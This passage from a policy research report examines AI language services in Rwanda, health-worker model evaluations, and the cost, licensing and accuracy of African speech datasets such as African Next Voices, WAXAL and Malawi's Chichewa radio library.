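According to Proto, a customer using the online version today names the institution, which the software checks against the central bank's register, then explains the problem and leaves contact details. The software sends the complaint to the institution and gives the customer a reference number for tracking the case. The institution has 15 working days to resolve the complaint. If it misses the deadline, the customer can go to the central bank, which supervises all of the system's more than 600 institutions. Proto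 says it trained its own language model for Kinyarwanda.

Sources other than Proto confirm that Intumwa is a working service. Gasana quoted the central bank's head of market conduct supervision on it in 2022, and AFI (2024), a network of financial regulators, published an article that names it among the bank's consumer-protection tools. But nearly all the figures on its performance come from Proto. The company reports 7,300 users in the latest month, up from 2,400. Women's share of complaints has risen from under 10% to 20%.

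Proto has published conflicting figures for how long complaints take to resolve. Its description of the service gives an average of 18 days, down from a peak of 44. In a September 2026 announcement, Proto (2026) gives 4 days, down from about 35. The figures may cover different periods or be based on different definitions of a resolved complaint.

A change in what counts as a complaint makes comparisons over time harder still. Intumwa used to log some general enquiries as complaints, and when Proto corrected this, the number of cases fell by 84% in a month. Averages from before and after the correction therefore cover very different mixes of cases. The rate at which institutions meet the 15-day deadline is more useful. Proto puts it at 47.8%, up 17 percentage points in a month.

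An independent national survey indicates that few people knew about Intumwa in 2024. Access to Finance Rwanda's *FinScope 2024, Financial Inclusion in Rwanda* (2025) reports where 13,994 people said they would turn with a problem they could not resolve with their financial institution. Only 23 named Intumwa and 96 the central bank, while 1,806 would go to the police. Almost three-quarters either didn't know or thought they could do nothing. The survey came out in June 2024, according to the finance ministry's *96% OF RWANDANS ARE FINANCIALLY INCLUDED* (2024), before the growth that Proto now reports. Intumwa had been running for more than a year by then, which suggests that making the service known was a bigger problem than the quality of its Kinyarwanda.

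### The planned agent for 30 districts

A second government agent has so far only been announced. In November 2025, Proto said it would work with the Ministry of Local Government and RISA to automate the handling of citizens' questions and complaints in all 30 districts (Proto, 2025). Staff at the ministry's contact centre currently do much of the sorting and forwarding by hand. The new agent would accept written and spoken Kinyarwanda over WhatsApp, SMS and Messenger. It will also be called Mbaza, although its supplier is Proto, not Digital Umuganda.

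The ministry's permanent secretary, Bob Gakire, publicly backed the plan, so the government is clearly interested. The Gates Foundation is supporting it through a $1.8 million grant to Proto that covers six countries. Design work started in October 2025, and Proto aimed to launch in early 2026. But in its June and September 2026 announcements about Rwanda, Proto presents Intumwa as its national service and does not mention the district agent, so there is no good evidence that the agent is running.

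Voice is also still to come for Intumwa, according to the September announcement. It would most help people who can't read easily, and it was the original reason for recording so much Kinyarwanda.

### Testing language models on health workers' questions

Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, who treat common illnesses, advise pregnant women and decide when to send someone to a clinic. Most have little formal medical training. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, Nature Health, February 2026) tested whether language models could answer these workers' questions. Digital Umuganda ran the study with the health non-profit PATH and other partners, and the Gates Foundation paid for it.

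In December 2024 the researchers trained 101 health workers from four districts to describe cases in a set order: the patient's condition, the background, their own assessment, what they had done and what they wanted to know. Over three weeks the workers recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda on a phone app. Digital Umuganda's speech recognition software transcribed them. Nurses then rejected 1,534 questions that were incomplete, inaudible or in the wrong format, which left 5,609. Language specialists checked every transcript and translation against the original and corrected mistakes.

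Fourteen general practitioners, six senior nurses and five language models wrote answers. Six senior doctors then scored a random sample of 524 question-and-answer pairs. For each question, they rated one human answer and five model answers from 1 to 5 on 11 metrics covering medical accuracy, reasoning, clarity, omissions, irrelevant material, possible harm, bias and knowledge of local conditions. Two doctors scored each answer separately and discussed any difference of more than one point. They could not agree on 18 of the questions, so the final results cover 506.

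All five models scored higher than the clinicians on every metric. The right-hand column below comes from the plan for a follow-up study. That plan, *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025), used agreement with medical consensus to approximate how often each would make the right referral.

| Source of answers | Average score in English (out of 5) | Agreement with medical consensus (%) |
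|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash (Google) | 4.56 | 92.0 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 4.53 | 91.2 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 4.49 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.16 | 83.8 |
| Meditron-70B, an open medical model | 3.99 | 79.7 |
| Rwandan general practitioners | about 3.7 | 73.3 |

The doctors scored 105 of the questions entirely in Kinyarwanda. Meditron's output was unusable. The other four models averaged 0.15 points lower than in English but still beat the clinicians. That drop is small compared with Gemini's lead of 0.83 points over the general practitioners.

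The study also bears on whether commercial models make national ones unnecessary. The researchers first translated questions into English with Digital Umuganda's own software, and language specialists left only 586 of 2,784 translations (21%) unchanged. After the researchers switched to GPT-4o, the specialists left 2,711 of about 2,825 (96%) unchanged. The two systems translated different questions, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. CLEAR Global's *Supporting digital inclusion for Kinyarwanda speakers* describes the considerable effort local speakers had put into Kinyarwanda translation, yet a general commercial model still did better.

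### What a good score leaves out

The doctors seem to have preferred the models' answers partly for their length. General practitioners' answers scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.38 for including important information. In one example, a health worker asked how to help a woman who had become distressed during a discussion commemorating the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi. The clinician suggested post-traumatic stress disorder and advised sending her to a psychiatrist. Gemini's answer included breathing exercises, questions to avoid, several places to refer her to and a warning about malnutrition. It was more complete, but a health worker might find the clinician's shorter answer easier to act on.

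The models also received unusually clean questions. Trained workers had recorded them in quiet places, nurses had removed the poor ones, and people had corrected the text. A health worker using such a tool on a home visit would have nobody to correct the speech recognition. If the software gets a child's age wrong, the model may give advice that suits a child of a different age.

All the models are now old. Google and OpenAI had released successors to theirs before the study appeared, so the scores don't reflect what Rwanda could deploy today. Newer models would probably do better, but their scores on this test couldn't be much higher because the best models already average over 4.5 out of 5.

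High ratings from doctors also don't show that patients do better. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested language-model assistance in Nigerian clinics and found, on average, no significant improvement on three measures of care. Health workers followed advice that matched the physician's decision only slightly more often than advice that didn't. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support* (2026), published in Nature Health, examined a tool in real use and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of consultations. More than half of these recommendations ended up in the clinician's final notes. The tool also removed an existing risk from the notes in 8.0% of consultations, so benefits and harms were about equally common. The two studies used different tools and health workers, but they show why Rwanda can't assume that better answers will lead to better care.

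The models' clearest advantage was cost per answer. The researchers paid general practitioners $5.43 per answer and nurses $3.80, probably more than such work would normally cost. A model's answer cost an average of $0.0035 in English and $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda, which requires more tokens.

Checking the answers would cost far more than producing them. The doctors received $9.17 per assessment. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that, even at a tenth of that rate, checking one answer per health worker every working day would cost over $13 million a year. Producing the same answers in Kinyarwanda would cost about $65,000. A national service would therefore have to check a small sample or rely on automatic checks, which researchers still need to develop and validate.

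### The follow-up study of 800 consultations

The follow-up study avoids some of these weaknesses by using real consultations. Menon and colleagues planned to have 100 health workers in the Nyabihu and Musanze districts record 800 conversations with consenting patients. Software transcribes the recordings and translates them into English, and GPT-4 then decides whether to refer the patient, suggests five possible diagnoses and proposes treatment. Panels of general practitioners judge GPT-4's decision and the health worker's, first from the conversation alone and then with information on how the patient was doing after 5 or 14 days.

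This study can show whether a model still makes good decisions when the questions come from ordinary speech and machine translation, which the first study did not test. The model's advice never reaches the health worker or the patient, so the study is safe to run, but it can't show whether a health worker would follow the advice or whether the patient would recover sooner.

Recruitment started in July 2025, according to PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025), and the researchers expected results late that year. In July 2026 the programme's page, PATH's *Large language models for health equity*, still listed only the study plan. Until the results are published, the main evidence for giving Rwandan health workers a language model is the scored answers.

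### GiveDirectly's chatbot in rural Rwanda

The charity GiveDirectly, which gives poor households one-off payments of about $1,000, offered recipients in rural Rwanda a general chatbot on WhatsApp, based on ChatGPT. The recipients had no special training in asking it questions. Between November 2025 and April 2026, 832 people had 21,169 interactions with it, about 25 each, including voice notes, photos and menu taps. GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026) reports that they asked about business plans and the payments, but also about marriage, sick children and which neighbours to trust.

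The Nature Health study found only a small loss in Kinyarwanda, but GiveDirectly's forum post *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility* calls the major models' support for the language "inconsistent and often poor". Voice was slow and unreliable, and the models had much more knowledge of Kigali, the capital, than of the villages. These findings can both be true because the study gave models corrected text about medical problems, a subject they had learned plenty about from other languages. GiveDirectly's users sent informal messages and voice notes, some of them about local markets that hardly appear in any training text.

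GiveDirectly could help settle the matter because it has also tried Proto's Kinyarwanda software. Proto (2026) says it joined the pilot later as a comparison with the large language models. Neither organisation's account includes the results. Published scores on the same messages would be valuable to Rwandan agencies, which now have little evidence beyond Proto's own claims of how well its language model works.

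The pilot measured only whether people could use the chatbot and what they used it for. GiveDirectly is now comparing different instructions for the model, and then plans to compare people who receive only cash with people who also receive the chatbot. It says it won't expand the service unless the chatbot measurably improves people's economic situation. None of the Rwandan government services has published a test of that kind.

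### What made Rwanda easier

Nearly everyone in Rwanda speaks Kinyarwanda, so one speech dataset can serve the whole country, and officials do not have to decide whose language to support first. Nigeria has 512 indigenous languages. It would have to repeat much of the work for each language it added, and many of them have far fewer speakers to justify the cost.

Rwanda also had public agencies that were ready to take part. RISA helped to gather the recordings, and the health authority ran the Covid-19 chatbot under its own name. The central bank had the power to supervise the institutions that people complain about, which no software company has. By December 2024, the government had given community health workers a smartphone app with step-by-step guidance, though only 1,500 of the 60,000 had received it. A language model could be deployed through that app if it proved safe.

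The government is now setting up a permanent agency for this work. The Cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency in June 2026, and President Paul Kagame appointed three of its leaders in October, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: National AI Agency Gets New Leaders* (2026). The new head of operations, Olivier Twagirayezu, previously directed the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub.

Money and skilled people are harder to secure. Foreign governments and foundations have paid for large parts of the work, and FAIR Forward, which funded the recordings and supported local companies with workshops and mentoring, has ended. In Devex's *Inside Germany's drive to democratize AI*, Mozilla's Remy Muhire credits GIZ with helping to create Rwanda's voice technology sector. The sector is still small. Carl Mabuka wrote in allAfrica's *Rwanda: From Policy to People* (2026) that when he needed someone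 to fine-tune a language model for Kinyarwanda, he could think of only two people in Kigali who could do it, and both were fully booked for the year. This is one person's experience, but with so few specialists available, government agencies will find it hard to check a supplier's claims or fix a model themselves.

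## African Next Voices: what a large speech dataset costs and what it buys

Rwanda's Common Voice recordings came from volunteers who read sentences aloud. African Next Voices, a research project that released its data in 2025, paid its speakers and had many of them talk without a script. It collected about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages. Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025) described the collection as the largest known dataset of African languages. The Gates Foundation provided most of the money and Meta provided some. The size of the Gates grant is public, so we can estimate what an hour of speech costs and compare that with how much speech recognition improves.

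Teams in Kenya and South Africa each collected about 3,000 hours of speech. That leaves roughly 3,000 hours for Data Science Nigeria, which recorded Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and its partner RobotsMali, which recorded Bambara in Mali. The Bambara set has about 423 hours from 512 speakers in and around Bamako, according to *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025).

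The count of 18 languages is slightly uncertain. *African languages for AI* (Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare, 2025), written by the project's leaders, lists only 17. That list includes Sepedi, but the published South African data has Xitsonga instead, so the figure of 18 may include both. If Sepedi is missing, the gap is serious because so little text exists in the language.

### How the teams found speakers

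*AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,677 people in Kenya speaking Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai or Somali. The team recruited them through local mobilisers, who were often respected community figures. Speakers used a phone app to record themselves reading sentences aloud, or answering a question or describing a picture for up to 90 seconds. These answers and descriptions made up 78% of the hours. Many speakers didn't want to give their ID and phone numbers, and many expected cash as soon as they finished. The app also failed on older, cheaper phones, which excluded some people who wanted to take part.

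*Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) recruited speakers in South Africa through online advertising, universities and community groups. Applicants sent in a short recording to show they spoke the language well, and the team checked their IDs and faces to prevent fraud. Most then recorded at home, in sessions of up to 20 minutes.

Both datasets contain far more young speakers than old ones. The Kenyan team wanted at least 15% of its speakers to come from each of five age groups, three of which covered people aged 40 or over, but fewer than 9% of the speakers whose age it knows were over 40. In the South African data, two thirds of the clips come from people under 30 and fewer than one in 200 from people over 60. Of all the Kenyan speakers, 64% had a tertiary education.

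Both teams also required quiet surroundings, and background noise accounted for 30.5% of the recordings the Kenyan team rejected. Clean recordings are easier to transcribe, but a health line has to recognize the speech of older callers on bad connections. The Center for Global Development points out that recordings of young men in towns may be easier to get but only partly meet that need.

### Pay, transcripts and licence

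The Kenyan team paid speakers $16 for each hour of approved recordings. Transcribers received $38 an hour and the people who reviewed their work $27. These rates were above Kenya's minimum wage. The South African team set different rates for different languages.

Read speech avoids the cost of transcription, but somebody has to supply the text. Wanzare and colleagues found that each approved hour takes 800 to 1,000 sentences, and they paid eight cents for each newly translated or written sentence. New text for an hour therefore costs $64 to $80, four or five times what the speaker earns. A team can save money by reusing sentences or taking them from existing publications, though the South African results below show the risk of doing so.

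All the published South African recordings have transcripts. In Kenya, transcribers covered 60% of the unscripted speech in Dholuo and all of it in Somali and Maasai. They wrote down every word and tagged long pauses and switches into another language.

Both teams released their data under CC BY 4.0, a licence that lets anyone, including companies, use and adapt the recordings if they credit the source. The Kenyan team asks users to fill in a request form and forbids using the data for surveillance, and the South African team forbids voice cloning. These conditions may be hard to enforce because, as Marivate and colleagues explain, the licence prohibits additional legal restrictions.

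The African Next Voices team chose the CC BY licence for its openness but acknowledges that it gives communities little control over their own speech. Two newer African licences are meant to give them more. The Nwulite Obodo licence sets different terms for users in developing countries and users elsewhere, and under the Esethu licence, licensing income funds new data and local jobs.

### Google's WAXAL

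Google paid for a similar project, WAXAL, in which five African universities, companies and other organisations collected the recordings between 2021 and 2024. At its launch it had 1,250 transcribed hours, according to TNX Africa (2026). It has grown since then, and Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *WAXAL*, describe a larger version:

| | African Next Voices | WAXAL |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recorded | about 9,000 hours | about 14,100 hours |
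| Transcribed | all of the South African data, most of the Kenyan | about 2,340 hours |
| Languages | 18 | 27, of which 19 have data for speech recognition |
| Type of speech | free speech and reading | descriptions of pictures, plus 247 hours of studio recordings |
| Funding | Gates Foundation, Meta | Google |
| Licence | CC BY 4.0 in Kenya and South Africa | CC BY 4.0 |

WAXAL has more hours of audio, but only about a sixth of them have transcripts. If the Kenyan rates are per hour of audio, as seems likely, transcribing and reviewing the rest would cost about $760,000. Until that is done, developers can use the untranscribed recordings only for the early training that needs no transcripts.

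The two projects complement each other because WAXAL's speech recognition data covers 19 languages that African Next Voices did not record. WAXAL also includes Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Kikuyu, which African Next Voices did record, but only as studio recordings for building synthetic voices.

Google's partners kept full ownership of the data they collected, but they also agreed to release it openly, which limits their control over it. The University of Ghana, for example, owns its recordings but can't charge a company for using the released version.

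### What an hour of speech costs

The Gates Foundation's grant was $2.2 million, according to Africanews (2025). Divided by 9,000 hours, that comes to about $244 an hour.

The full cost was higher than $244 an hour, because that figure excludes Meta's contribution and any salaries and equipment that the universities paid for themselves. Wanzare and colleagues write that the Gates Foundation funded their work "in whole", and Maseno University's *The African Next Voices Workshop* describes the Kenyan part as a one-year pilot with Gates funding. The South African team, however, acknowledges both a Gates grant and a gift from Meta. In *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Meta's researchers confirm that the company gave the project money and other resources. The $244 figure is right only if the $2.2 million covered every country. The cost per transcribed hour is higher still, because some of the Kenyan speech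 has no transcript.

As a rough check, recording, transcribing and reviewing an hour of free speech at the Kenyan pay rates would cost $81, about a third of $244. The remaining two thirds is plausible, since the team also had to pay for field coordinators, travel, hotels and venues, and develop an app that could handle more than 12,000 active users. On these figures, the speaker gets about 7% of the money.

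At $244 an hour, 200 hours of speech would cost about $49,000. Recording that much in each of 2,000 African languages would cost nearly $98 million, and smaller languages would probably cost more per hour. For Maasai and Somali, the Kenyan team had to translate more of the text and pay recruitment coordinators for each speaker. Existing recordings, such as Malawi's radio archives, may be a cheaper source. CLEAR Global concludes that current datasets and spending are unlikely to be enough for most of Africa's languages.

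### How much accuracy more hours buy

The best evidence on how accuracy depends on the amount of data comes from Kinyarwanda. In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on between one and 1,400 hours of speech and tested every version on the same 1,000 recordings. They used existing data, so the costs below are what the same number of hours would cost at the African Next Voices price. The last column shows the cost of the added hours per percentage point reduction in the word error rate.

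| Hours of training data | WER (%) | Cost at $244 an hour | Cost per percentage point removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.41 | – | – |
| 1 | 47.63 | $244 | – |
| 50 | 12.51 | $12,200 | $340 |
| 100 | 10.90 | $24,400 | $7,600 |
| 200 | 9.82 | $48,800 | $22,600 |
| 500 | 8.24 | $122,000 | $46,300 |
| 1,000 | 7.65 | $244,000 | $207,000 |
| 1,400 | 7.14 | $342,000 | $191,000 |

The first 50 hours of speech remove most of the errors. After 500 hours, each further percentage-point reduction in errors costs around $200,000, which is more than the first 500 hours cost in total. That may still be worth spending on a language whose speech service has millions of users, but the same money would buy 50 hours in each of 16 other languages.

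CLEAR Global's pooled estimate, a 19.2% cut in the error rate for each doubling of the data, is a power law:

WER = a × hours^(−b)

Here a depends on the language and model, and b measures how quickly errors fall. Each doubling of the hours multiplies the error rate by 0.808, so 2^(−b) = 0.808 and b ≈ 0.308. To halve the error rate, a developer needs about 9.5 times as many hours, because 9.5^(−0.308) ≈ 0.5.

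Kinyarwanda's error rate fell more slowly than the pooled rule predicts, by an average of about 11% with each doubling of the data between 50 and 1,400 hours. Under the pooled rule, the error rate would fall from 10.90% at 100 hours to 5.45% at 950 hours, but the measured rate at 1,000 hours was 7.65%. At Kinyarwanda's pace, halving the error rate would take roughly 60 times as much data.

CLEAR Global offers the pooled estimate only as an illustration. It combines results from different languages, models and amounts of data, and it includes the very steep improvement from the first few hours of speech, so a funder shouldn't use it to predict how much the next 500 hours will help.

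Gains also slowed early in other experiments, though at different points. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) compared four models and found slower gains beyond 50 to 100 hours in the languages with more data. One model's error rate in Afrikaans fell from 22.7% with one hour of data to 3.23% with 50. *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six languages. Increasing the data from 150 to 450 hours cut the character error rate of Meta's MMS model by just 0.7 percentage points. For models like MMS, where developers train only a small added part, the researchers recommend an initial target of 150 to 200 hours.

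The South African team trained a smaller version of Whisper on 50, 150 and 250 hours of speech. In isiZulu, the error rate fell from 31.7% to 23.0% with 150 hours, but only to 22.8% with 250. In Xitsonga, it fell from 24.6% to 17.4% and then to 12.7%. Tshivenda seemed to stop improving after 150 hours, but its training set contains only about 215 hours, so the last step added about 65 hours rather than 100. Each model went through its data only once, so the models with more data also trained for longer, which may account for part of the improvement.

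It is unclear from these results whether African Next Voices should have recorded less in each language. Kikuyu has 754 hours, and the Kenyan total of 3,005 could have covered 15 languages at 200 hours each. But the Kinyarwanda recordings were mostly clear, with one speaker and little background noise, and so were the test recordings. A dataset that has to cover several dialects, and topics from farming to banking, probably needs more hours before progress slows. I expect an extra 200 hours would help most if they came from the older speakers who are now missing.

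### When more hours don't help

The type of speech can matter more than the amount. Marivate and colleagues compared their recordings with NCHLT Speech, an older state-funded collection in which people only read sentences aloud. A model trained on NCHLT had a 14% error rate on other NCHLT recordings but 71% on the new ones. A model trained on the new recordings had error rates of 24% on its own test set and 29% on NCHLT. The new data is therefore much more useful for a service that has to understand ordinary speech.

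Even a large dataset can be of little use if its transcripts are bad, as happened with Kikuyu and Fulani in the experiments CLEAR Global collected. Akera and colleagues had 270 hours of Kikuyu speech, nearly twice as much as in those experiments, and still got an average error rate of 30.3%, whereas the rate for Kinyarwanda had been 12.5% with 50 hours.

To find out why, they examined the 2,187 Kikuyu test clips with error rates of 40% or more. An automatic check attributed 38.6% of these to noisy or unclear reference transcripts, so the model may have been right and the reference wrong. This share is approximate because the check also counted very short transcripts as noisy if their error rate was high. The check found no clear cause for almost half of the clips.

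Some of these faults are easy to fix. The stray tags in CLEAR Global's Kikuyu data marked pauses and language switches, much like the tags the Kenyan transcribers use. The data may have been an early version of the African Next Voices recordings, though CLEAR Global doesn't name the source. A developer who knows what the tags mean can delete them in minutes. Otherwise, the model will be trained to write them.

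The South African data has a different problem. Read speech should be easier to recognise than free speech, but in isiZulu the error rate was 20.9% for read speech and 17.8% for free speech. The team had taken many of the sentences for reading from websites and magazines, and some were in English. At least one speaker translated the English into isiZulu while reading, so correct transcriptions of what the speaker said counted as errors.

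The choice of model can also cancel the benefit of good data. After fine-tuning on WAXAL, Whisper still had error rates of 93% in Amharic and 106% in Malagasy. Its tokeniser splits each Amharic character into several pieces, and the model often failed to reassemble them. In Malagasy, it kept repeating words. Google's Gemma 3n, trained on the same recordings, had error rates of 41% in Amharic and 23% in Malagasy.

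### Synthetic speech as a substitute

Developers can try to generate recordings when real ones are expensive. In the SynVoices project, CLEAR Global and the software company Dimagi used language models to write sentences and speech software to read them aloud, then trained speech recognisers on the result.

This helped least in Dholuo and Chichewa, where the need was greatest. Their recognisers improved by only around 6% and were still not good enough for practical use. The method depends on a language model that can write the language and a synthetic voice that can speak it, and both are usually poor when the language has little data. Some models wrote Hausa when asked for Kanuri, a language spoken around Lake Chad.

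Although the available synthetic voices were all male, adding them to human recordings did not seem to make the recognisers less accurate on women's speech, which was better than expected. The evidence is limited, because CLEAR Global found outright errors in the test data.

### Are skilled evaluators now the scarce resource?

Vukosi Marivate, who led the South African recordings, argues in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) that finding people to judge AI systems has become harder than building the systems. Marivate points out that developers can quickly extend a model to dozens of new languages, but can't train linguists and other skilled speakers as fast. Older software did narrow tasks such as labelling nouns, which researchers could score automatically. But someone has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is true, safe, natural and culturally appropriate,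 and few people can do this in a small language.

Marivate also blames the way the work is organised. A small group of multilingual academics does much of it, while other annotators are badly paid and have no say in how companies use the results. He estimates that at least 150 of Africa's 2,144 languages have some form of speech recognition, but AfroBench, one of the broadest benchmarks, tests only 64.

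His paper reviews selected studies and doesn't count evaluators or measure how long projects wait for them, so it can't show that evaluators are scarcer than recordings. But independent evidence supports the argument. In CLEAR Global's work, a text's rating sometimes depended more on which linguist scored it than on which model wrote it. In Rwanda, checking the health answers would have cost far more than generating them.

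The shortage is probably less severe for speech recognition than for chatbots, because a literate Kalenjin speaker can learn to check a transcript, while medical advice in Kalenjin has to be checked by a clinician who speaks the language. Funders can also pay for evaluation directly. The Gates Foundation's *Makerere University College of Computing and Information Sciences* (2024) records a grant of $249,400 for a speech recognition benchmark and guidelines, about the price of 1,000 hours of recordings.

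Diack and colleagues tried using a language model as the evaluator. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the fine-tuned Gemma model's transcripts with the correct ones and scored how much of the meaning they preserved, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.74, although the word error rate was 43%, so many of the errors were minor. Others changed the meaning, as in an Akan example where the transcript described women who were standing as women at a shop counter.

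Native speakers scored 99 of the same transcripts, and their scores correlated with Gemini's at 0.71. Gemini's scores are therefore good enough for comparing two versions of a model, but the check covered only Akan and Amharic. The scores may be much less reliable for a language such as Ikposo, and checking them would require Ikposo speakers.

### Paying for data by what it makes possible

Paying for speech data by the hour gives collectors a reason to record whoever is easiest to reach. The Center for Global Development proposes paying people based on how much their data enables services that others use. Governments, foundations and companies would jointly commit the money in advance, much as donors once promised to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries to encourage manufacturers to supply them. The data would be open to everyone, and services built on it would share information about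 what users ask while protecting their privacy.

Someone would first have to confirm that the data is good. A central office can't judge whether a recording sounds natural to farmers in a rural part of the Democratic Republic of Congo, so the think tank suggests that speakers review each other's work. But the speakers could agree to approve everything and share the money. Using several reviewers from similar but distant communities would make such collusion harder, though a language spoken in only a few villages may not have any distant communities.

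Attribution is the harder problem, and the Center for Global Development admits that it has no solution yet. Suppose a farming hotline in Kalenjin attracts 100,000 users. Its speech recogniser was trained on recordings in Kalenjin and related languages, and on the company's own data. A developer could retrain the model without one group's recordings and measure the difference, but this is expensive, and the result depends on the model's other training data. In Kinyarwanda, adding 50 hours of recordings improved a model trained on only one hour by 35 percentage points, but improved a model already trained on 50 hours by less than two. Two groups that each recorded 50 equally good hours could therefore both claim to have made the service possible.

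Payment by use would also come too late for the Kenyan speakers, who wanted their money on the day they recorded, years before any service might exist. Somebody would still have to pay them in advance and risk that nobody uses the data. Because payments would rise with the number of users, Hausa would attract more collectors than Maasai. The think tank accepts this to some extent, since it wants scarce money to go first to data that can support useful services for large groups of people.

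A funder could start by paying part of a grant according to how much the new data improves a speech recogniser on a hidden test. The Kenyan and South African teams have each set aside 5% of their recordings for such tests. Paying this way would reward accurate transcripts as well as hours of recording, but the tests would need to include recordings of the older and rural callers whose speech a public service has to recognise.

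## Malawi's Chichewa library: licensing radio archives and published text

African Next Voices paid thousands of people to record new speech. In Malawi, the World Bank is using Gates Foundation money to collect Chichewa recordings and text that radio stations, publishers and government offices already hold. By June 2026 it had collected about 7,000 hours of radio programmes, according to The Nation's *World Bank picks Malawi for first local language AI project*. Recording that much speech at the African Next Voices price of $244 an hour would cost about $1.7 million. The saving is smaller than that, because somebody still has to transcribe the programmes and agree with their owners on who may use them.

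### What the World Bank is collecting

More than 20 million people speak Chichewa, which is the national language of Malawi and is also spoken in Zambia, Mozambique and Zimbabwe. In November 2025 the World Bank presented its plan for a "Chichewa Digital Language Library" at the Malawi University of Business and Applied Sciences (MUBAS). According to MUBAS's invitation, *Join Us for an Innovative Discussion on AI and Language Access* (2025), the Bank plans to build the library with local publishers, media houses and the National Statistical Office, and it would be used to train AI models. The Bank, which already runs large open data portals, proposed hosting language datasets on its platform, starting with Chichewa.

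Seven months later Holly Krambeck, who manages the Bank's development data programme, told a workshop in Lilongwe that the project had gathered material from all three kinds of source. One contributor is Nation Publications Limited, which publishes the newspaper The Nation, according to Nyasa Times' *Malawi Set for AI Breakthrough as World Bank and Gates Foundation Launch* (2026). ITWeb's *Malawi develops Chichewa AI models* reports that the planned uses include text and voice chatbots for small farmers, support for health workers and financial services. There is no published model or error rate yet by which to judge the library.

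Publishers' archives could add a lot of text. The *Chichewa News Dataset*, an earlier collection from The Nation's website, the state broadcaster and the Catholic station Radio Maria, has 3,482 articles and about 930,000 words. That is small for training a language model, but the same organisations probably have far more in their archives.

### Why an hour of radio is worth less than an hour of transcribed speech

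Developers can use untranscribed radio only for early training, in which the software learns to predict short hidden stretches of a recording. It learns which sounds Chichewa has and how they tend to follow one another, but not which letters stand for them. A recogniser trained this way on all 7,000 hours would still need some transcribed speech before it could write any words.

At Kenyan rates, transcription and review cost $65 an hour, so transcribing all 7,000 hours would cost about $455,000. Transcribing 200 hours would cost $13,000, and in Kinyarwanda that amount of transcribed speech was enough to bring the error rate just below 10%. The cheapest sensible plan is therefore to transcribe a few hundred well-chosen hours and use the rest for early training. Chichewa may need more transcribed speech than Kinyarwanda did, because radio is harder to work with than the mostly clear Kinyarwanda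 recordings. The archive also holds less than 7,000 hours of useful speech, since programmes contain music, people talking over each other and repeated advertisements.

Some transcripts may already exist, because newsreaders usually read from a script. Software can match a script to the recording and cut both into sentences. A speech recogniser could also produce first drafts for people to correct. The World Bank Group published a small *Chichewa speech dataset* (2022) with transcripts, which could help to train one. But the Chichewa recognisers in CLEAR Global's experiments with synthetic speech were not good enough for practical use, so the drafts would need heavy correction.

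One advantage of radio over most recordings made for AI is that phone-in programmes are likely to include older and rural people speaking freely on bad lines. The Kenyan and South African teams found these speakers the hardest to recruit. Phone-ins are probably the most valuable programmes to transcribe, but they also raise the most difficult questions about consent.

### Who owns a radio programme, and what "data trust" means

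A station usually owns the copyright in its broadcasts, but a programme may include a song or script whose copyright belongs to someone else. A caller's voice can also be personal information. Okorie and Marivate (2024), in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*, point out that copyright can protect a speech database as a whole, while privacy law protects the people whose voices are in it. If a farmer phoned a station years ago about a failed harvest, the station can license its copyright in the programme, but it can't consent to AI training on the farmer's behalf.

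ITWeb describes the Chichewa material as licensed, but the terms of those licences are unpublished. The public information leaves large gaps:

| Question | Public information | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the rights? | The project uses licensed content and promises to protect intellectual property | Whether contributors keep all their rights, and what happens to the rights of musicians, writers and callers |
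| Who may train on the material? | The library is for AI models that serve Malawians | Whether any developer can use it, and whether companies have to pay |
| Who gets paid? | The Gates Foundation funds the project | The budget, and whether stations and publishers receive a fee |
| Who will run the library? | The World Bank offered to help host it, and the plan includes "national stewardship" | Which Malawian institution will take over, with what powers and money |

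According to ITWeb, the project is called the Malawi Low Resource Language Data Trust Initiative, though other accounts call it a library. In a data trust, trustees look after data on behalf of a defined group of people and decide who may use it under written rules. The organisers have not published such rules or named trustees or beneficiaries, so "data trust" currently describes what they intend to create.

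The library's usefulness will depend on these details. Suppose a start-up in Blantyre wants 500 hours of radio for a farming hotline. If the library is open, the company can download them the same day. If trustees control access, it has to apply, perhaps pay, and accept that a station might later withdraw its programmes. If the licences cover only the World Bank's own project, the start-up has to negotiate with every station again.

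### How African researchers lost JW300

African researchers have already built on a large collection of text without secure rights to it. The Jehovah's Witnesses publish magazines and other material online in hundreds of languages. In 2019 Željko Agić and Ivan Vulić used software to match sentences in this material with their translations and released the result as JW300. It has about 109 million sentences in 343 languages, according to *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* (2021).

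JW300 was an unusually large source of text for African languages. It typically has 50,000 to 100,000 sentences even in languages with little other text, while the Bible provides at most about 30,000 verses in each language. *HausaMT v1.0* (2020) used 223,723 sentences from JW300 for English–Hausa translation. Adelani ranks the Jehovah's Witnesses' publications second only to the Bible as a source of text in African languages.

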